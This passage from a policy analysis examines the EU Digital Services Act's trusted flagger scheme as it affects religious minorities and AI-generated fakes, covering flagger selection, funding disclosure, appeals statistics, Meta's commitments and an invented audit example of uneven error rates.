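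Austria and a few other states still punish some insults to religion, so a flagger there can present a doctrinal complaint as a legal one. Regulators could address this by approving flaggers only for other kinds of illegal speech. Notices about religious insult would then go through the ordinary queue, and prosecutors could still pursue the insults.

The larger gap is that platforms mostly enforce their own rules, which were the basis for 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Restricting trusted flaggers to a list of offences would not stop platform partners from reporting lawful posts.

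People who suffer lawful abuse are at a disadvantage. One interviewed flagger said that its daily work often covers harmful but legal material, which the DSA leaves out. A fake clip of an imam banning pork from a school would probably get no priority. A Muslim association could still report it through the ordinary form, but the report would probably be handled more slowly.

### Several flaggers instead of one

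If only one body has a priority channel for reporting religious hatred, nobody with equal access can report what it ignores. Approving several bodies reduces that risk, but it also spreads scarce money more thinly, and priority becomes less of an advantage as more organisations have it.

A single panel with members from many faiths would be cheaper, but it can still exclude people. Jehovah's Witnesses have no vote on Singapore's council, and the faiths that do have seats may unite against an unpopular sect. If several rival groups could be flaggers, the sect could at least apply to become one.

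Three civil society groups have sent Appeals Centre Europe, a body that reviews platforms' decisions, more than 1,000 disputes about posts that platforms had left up. The Slovak association digiQ complained about hatred of Roma, migrants, Muslims and Jews, among others, mostly in Slovak. Poland's "Never Again" Association sent mainly antisemitic posts in Polish, and the Belgium-based Media Diversity Institute Global covered ethnic hatred among Balkan communities in the EU. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), reviewers disagreed with the platform in 84% of digiQ's cases, 64% of Never Again's and 67% of the institute's.

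These groups know things the platforms missed, and digiQ's record suggests that one organisation can speak for several minorities. Yet the Centre knew of only a handful of its decisions that platforms had carried out, and adding flaggers will achieve little on a platform that ignores good evidence.

The selection of flaggers may also favour causes that already have organisations. The European Network of Migrant Women's *Submission on the Guidelines on the trusted flagger mechanism under Article 22* (2026) warns that the scheme could reinforce unequal enforcement unless it draws more on expertise in violence against women. Threats against a migrant woman over her religion may go unreported if a women's group and an anti-racism group each assume that the other will report them.

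### Funding and state ties

Funding disclosure makes it harder for a ministry or political party to work through an apparently independent association. EDRi's *Trusted Flaggers guide for designation* (2023) lists a transparent funding structure among a flagger's obligations, but the final Article 22 contains no such condition.

All seven organisations in the interview study named their funding sources on their websites anyway, though organisations that volunteer for research may be more open than most. Belgium's telecoms regulator, BIPT, asks applicants for annual accounts, voting rules and conflict-of-interest rules (*Trusted flaggers list of supporting documents for application*). The regulator can use these documents to check an applicant, but a user whose post was removed does not see them.

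In its July 2026 submission to the Commission, the Global Network Initiative asked for flaggers' government ties to be shown to users in statements of reasons, as well as in annual reports. It also wants platforms to publish how many notices they accept and reject, with separate figures for state-linked and other flaggers. If a platform accepted 99% of notices from state bodies and 60% from charities on similar content, outsiders would have grounds to suspect that it was deferring to the state.

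In its *Input to the European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Trusted Flagger Mechanism* (2026), Euroconsumers argues that regulators should request extra information about funding or partnerships only when they have concrete reasons to doubt an applicant. The two positions could be reconciled if every flagger published a page naming its main funders and any role the state has in its governance, and regulators asked for contracts only if something seemed wrong.

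Even that page would have a drawback. Tech Policy Press notes that an association that gets 80% of its income from a government agency can raise concerns, whatever content it reports. Critics of Germany's REspect! have already used its public funding against it, but they didn't need a special disclosure rule to do so, and hiding the money would probably have hurt REspect! more.

### Should users learn who complained?

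The DSA requires platforms to name a notifier in the statement of reasons only where strictly necessary. The Commission's draft guidelines recommend stating that a restriction followed a trusted flagger's notice. If five of a congregation's sermons were restricted after such notices, the congregation would then know that trusted flaggers were involved, but not whether the notices came from one body or several.

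Naming the flagger would expose such a campaign and help the congregation complain to the right regulator. YouTube already tells uploaders who made a copyright claim against them, so naming flaggers is practical. Naming them is more dangerous when the notice concerns threats from an armed extremist group. A small Jewish or Muslim association might stop reporting if every uploader received its name.

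Platforms could compromise between naming flaggers and keeping them anonymous by giving each one a stable code. A congregation that received five notices from the same flagger would see the same code on all of them and could ask the regulator to investigate, and a court could order disclosure of the name. The code would not hide a flagger's identity in a country with only one flagger for hate speech, because people could guess whose it was. Public authorities have a weaker claim to secrecy, so platforms should always name the authority, but never the individual employee who wrote the notice.

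### Labels for harmless fakes

When a video's only fault is that AI made it, a label corrects the false impression and leaves the video online. This protects satire, historical films and harmless fake sermons. But viewers may overlook the label, as many did with one fake video of the pope on TikTok.

The approach must not extend to more harmful deception. In March 2026 the non-profit International Media Support complained about a TikTok video that used AI to change a real newsreader's voice and lip movements, so that the newsreader appeared to report Russian missile launches against Ukraine. Appeals Centre Europe found that the video broke TikTok's rules on AI-generated content because it used a trusted news source to mislead people on a matter of public importance. The video was still online in mid-April.

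Labels can also silence people. About a third of the disputed clips that WITNESS's experts examined were authentic media that somebody had called AI-made. If a platform put an AI label on a genuine recording of police beating worshippers, viewers would dismiss it, and the worshippers would need a way to appeal. Appeals Centre Europe began accepting disputes over warning screens and demotions in March 2026, but it is less clear whether a plain label counts as a restriction that users can challenge.

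### Appeals and how often they succeed

The statement of reasons that a user receives after a removal must also explain how to challenge the removal. The user can complain to the platform for free, and the DSA does not let the platform decide the complaint by automated means alone. The user can also go to a certified out-of-court dispute body or to a court, with or without complaining to the platform first.

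Published reversal rates are high:

| Who reviewed the decision | Period | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms themselves, 165 million appealed decisions | Up to February 2026 | 30% |
| Out-of-court bodies, closed cases on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | First half of 2025 | 52% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, cases where it saw the content | April 2025 to March 2026 | 59% |
| User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin | 2025 | 84.4% |

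The first two figures come from the European Commission and the last from *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues. People appeal when they think they have a case, so none of these figures measures the share of all moderation decisions that were wrong. They also don't separate out removals that followed a trusted flagger's notice.

Missing evidence inflates some reversal rates. If a platform does not send the disputed content, Appeals Centre Europe can decide for the user by default, and it did so 7,378 times in the year to March 2026. Counting those decisions would raise its reversal rate from 59% to 88%. At User Rights, the rate falls to 72.1% when only cases with a substantive legal review are counted.

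The breakdown is more useful for minorities. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with 52% of the removals it reviewed and 63% of the decisions to leave content up. For hate speech, it reversed 35 of 77 removals (45%) and 1,006 of 1,433 decisions to leave a post online (70%). These figures show that platforms often leave up hate that breaks their own rules even after somebody has reported it. They don't show how much more common this is than wrongful removal, because civil society groups sent many of the hate speech cases in bulk. The Centre also reversed 36 of 45 decisions to leave up suspected scams, the category closest to the fake bishop's medicine advert.

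Trusted flaggers get priority only for reports of illegal content. Appeals Centre Europe judges whether platforms followed their own rules and does not take disputes about illegal content. A mosque whose sermon was removed because of a trusted flagger's notice would therefore have to find another of the nine certified bodies that covered its language and type of dispute, or go to court.

Winning a dispute may not restore a removed sermon, because the dispute bodies' decisions are not binding. Eder and colleagues report that the outcome matched the recommendation of User Rights, one of these bodies, in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok but only about 13% at Meta, including cases where User Rights agreed with the platform. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok and under 7% at Meta. Appeals Centre Europe, another dispute body, took 65 days on average to decide, by which time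 a sermon for Ramadan or Easter has lost most of its audience.

### What Meta has promised

The commitments that the Commission made binding on Meta on 30 November 2026 cover the start of this process. EU users will be able to reach the form for reporting illegal content on Facebook and Instagram in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Meta will fill in the web address and a signed-in user's name, and will stop urging people to consult a lawyer first. Users will be able to choose a category, such as fraud, instead of giving a legal explanation.

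These changes should help people whom no flagger represents. But a ticked box is less informative than an explanation, so reviewers may still give a specialist's notice more weight. Simpler reporting also makes it easier for a hostile group to mass-report a minority's posts.

Meta will also improve appeals by giving users a text box to explain their complaint and letting them attach up to three files. A mosque accused of posting a fake sermon could attach the full recording of Friday prayers. Meta will also separate reports of illegal content more clearly from reports of content that breaks its own rules, which may make its records of trusted flaggers' work more accurate.

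Meta's commitments do not settle how it will judge the new evidence. Martha Dimitratou runs Repro Uncensored, which monitors online censorship and has documented more than 700 reports across Europe this year, over 360 of them in EU countries. *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Dimitratou asks who will review users' files and how much of the work Meta will automate, and that she wants the Commission to press Meta to set deadlines for lifting unlawful suspensions. The Commission told the same outlet that closing this part of its case did not mean it had found Meta compliant with all the reporting rules.

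### Restoring accounts

Wrongly suspending a congregation's account does more damage than wrongly removing one post, since the congregation also loses its archive, followers and contacts. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but had reviewed fewer than 150 by the end of March 2026, because platforms rarely supplied the content in question. It reversed 35% of the suspensions it could review.

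Flaggers could help with appeals, since platforms know them and sometimes answer their emails. At least one organisation in the interview study already does this. A general duty to help would make unfunded flaggers handle appeals for free and take time from their main work of getting illegal content removed.

A narrower duty would be fairer. A flagger that learns its notice was wrong should have to tell the platform in writing, ask it to restore the post or account, and record the correction in its annual report. This would add little work for an accurate flagger. It would also give users who know who flagged them a reason to contact the flagger directly.

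### An audit that looks for uneven mistakes

Appeals reveal only the errors that users contest, and people who distrust platforms may not appeal. A regulator could look for uncontested errors by auditing a sample of a flagger's notices.

In this invented example, a regulator draws 200 notices that a trusted flagger sent last year. Independent lawyers read the posts and decide whether each notice was right to call them illegal:

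| Posts reported | Notices checked | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| By members of one religious minority | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| By everyone else | 150 | 2 | 1.3% |
| Total | 200 | 12 | 6% |

The flagger's total error rate of 6% looks respectable, but 10 of its 12 mistaken notices are about the minority's 50 posts, and only two are about the other 150. A notice about the minority's posts is therefore 15 times as likely to be wrong as any other. If mistakes fell on posts at random, the chance of ten or more hitting the minority's posts would be about one in 50,000, so bad luck is a very poor explanation. The flagger may be hostile to the minority, or it may have nobody who reads the minority's language well enough to recognise a proverb or a joke.

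None of this would be visible in the flagger's annual report, which does not have to show whose posts the notices concerned. If the platform removed all 200 posts, the report would show a removal rate of 100%, with the 12 mistakes counted as successes.

A simple random sample could miss the problem too. Suppose the invented flagger sent 10,000 notices, of which only 200 concerned the minority. With the same two error rates, its overall rate would be 1.7%, so the total alone would look even better. A random sample of 200 notices would include about four concerning the minority, and perhaps one of those would be an error. The regulator should therefore sample notices about the minority's posts separately.

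Sorting authors by religion would create another risk, since a list of believers is sensitive personal data. Auditors could instead group posts by language, subject or the page's public description, and publish only the rates. They would also need to check tips that the flagger chose not to pass on, because selective reporting would not show up as errors in the notices.

The results could help regulators interpret the DSA's suspension rule, which depends on an undefined "significant number" of poor notices. Twelve errors in 200 might not qualify. A regulator could announce that it will also look at error rates within each affected group, and investigate if one is far above the others and the sample is big enough to rule out chance. The first time it finds a problem, it could ask the flagger to hire a competent reader of the language concerned and pause notices in that language until then.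 It would suspend the flagger if the errors continued or if it found that they were deliberate.

This would cost regulators money, and the lawyers would sometimes disagree about whether a post was illegal. A flagger might also avoid a minority's posts altogether to protect its score, even when those posts contained real threats against women or other minorities. The check on unreported tips would help catch that.

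### What groups asked for in 2026

The Commission's consultation on its draft guidelines, which closed on 10 July, drew support for several of these ideas. *Joint submission from Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and ARTICLE 19* (2026) asked the Commission to acknowledge that platforms may check priority notices less thoroughly than others. The two groups want regulators to generally refuse the status to law enforcement bodies and to watch for applicants too close to a government. They also want platforms to keep their voluntary programmes, so that organisations outside the EU or without the status do not lose access.

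Voluntary flagging programmes make it harder to protect lawful speech, because partners can report content that breaks no law. But they may be the only priority channel available to a Sikh or Ahmadi group outside Europe. Requiring platforms to publish each partner's name and how often its reports lead to removal would be better than closing the programmes, with exceptions for partners who could face violence.

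BVDW's *Trusted Flagger Guidelines* (2026) opposes a single approach for every platform and calls for outcome-focused rules that reflect each company's size and risks. But the flaggers interviewed months before the consultation wanted more uniform treatment, shared templates and better introductions to platforms from regulators. The internet industry association eco, which published *Trusted Flagger* (2026), also called for harmonised implementation. Small minority organisations have the most to gain from a common form, because they cannot spare staff to learn a different one for each platform.

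Groups also differ on how closely regulators should supervise flaggers. The Global Network Initiative wants government-linked flaggers to reapply every two years, and would tie reapplication to minimum standards for the precision of their notices. Euroconsumers puts more weight on fair treatment, and wants flaggers to see the findings and the reasons before a regulator revokes their status. A regulator could do both, since frequent checks on state bodies would not weaken a charity's right to a hearing.

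EFF and ARTICLE 19 want "adequate mechanisms" against retaliation but did not describe them. A regulator could keep employees' names and home addresses out of public files, publicly confirm when a complaint against a flagger proves baseless, and pay for legal advice. A 2024 EU directive also lets courts dismiss early some manifestly unfounded lawsuits brought to silence public debate. None of these measures would have stopped the United States from barring HateAid's leaders from entering the country.

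### One state council or several organisations?

An EU government that wants religious bodies to help report AI-generated hate and fraud could give priority status to a single state religious council. It could instead give that status to several community organisations and let them report only fraud, threats and incitement.

| | State religious council | Several community organisations |
|---|---|---|
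| May report | Any illegal content, including religious insult | Fraud, threats and incitement |
| Most likely to be left out | Groups that the council does not recognise | Groups too small to run an organisation |
| If the flagger is biased | No other religious body has priority | Another organisation can report what it ignored |
| If a platform refuses a notice | Possible conflict with the state | Liability only if the content is plainly illegal |
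| Cost | One office | Staff and legal advice for each body |

Both could deal with the medicine advert that features a fake bishop. The council might act faster, because a bishop's office would know whom to call and the council's staff would not depend on donations.

The designs differ more when a breakaway congregation posts a genuine sermon. A council that considered the preacher a heretic could report the sermon as a religious insult or claim that it was an AI fake. A community organisation would have no listed offence to cite. It could still dishonestly call the sermon fraudulent, but the audit would count that as an error, and using the same code on all of the organisation's notices would help the congregation prove a pattern of false reports.

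If somebody posts an AI-made video threatening the congregation, the council has little reason to help people it does not recognise. Under the other design, the congregation could turn to an anti-racism group or seek flagger status itself. A very small congregation would struggle to staff the work, but a shared office could employ the lawyers while each community supplied its knowledge of language and history. That office would need money, ideally from a fund that no single ministry or church controlled.

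Adding every safeguard would improve the council but would not remove the main problem. The state would be auditing a body it had created, and disclosure would only confirm a link everybody already knew about. A fixed list of offences depends on the state's criminal law. In Pakistan, where an Ahmadi commits an offence by claiming to be a Muslim, the council could follow the list exactly and still report people for their beliefs. The safeguards would work best in countries whose courts and regulators already protect minorities.

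If community organisations could flag only three offences, they would miss some harmful content, such as the lawful clip of the imam and the pork ban. They could ask for a label on it, but the request would have no legal priority. The limit is still reasonable because it keeps lawful religious argument out of the priority channel.

The government could still use the council's knowledge without giving it priority status. A platform or flagger would ask whether the bishop recorded the advert or whether a verse appears in scripture, and the council would reply with evidence that outsiders could check. The council would have no say in whether the post stayed up. If the recording embarrassed the council or one of its members, the platform would need a second source.
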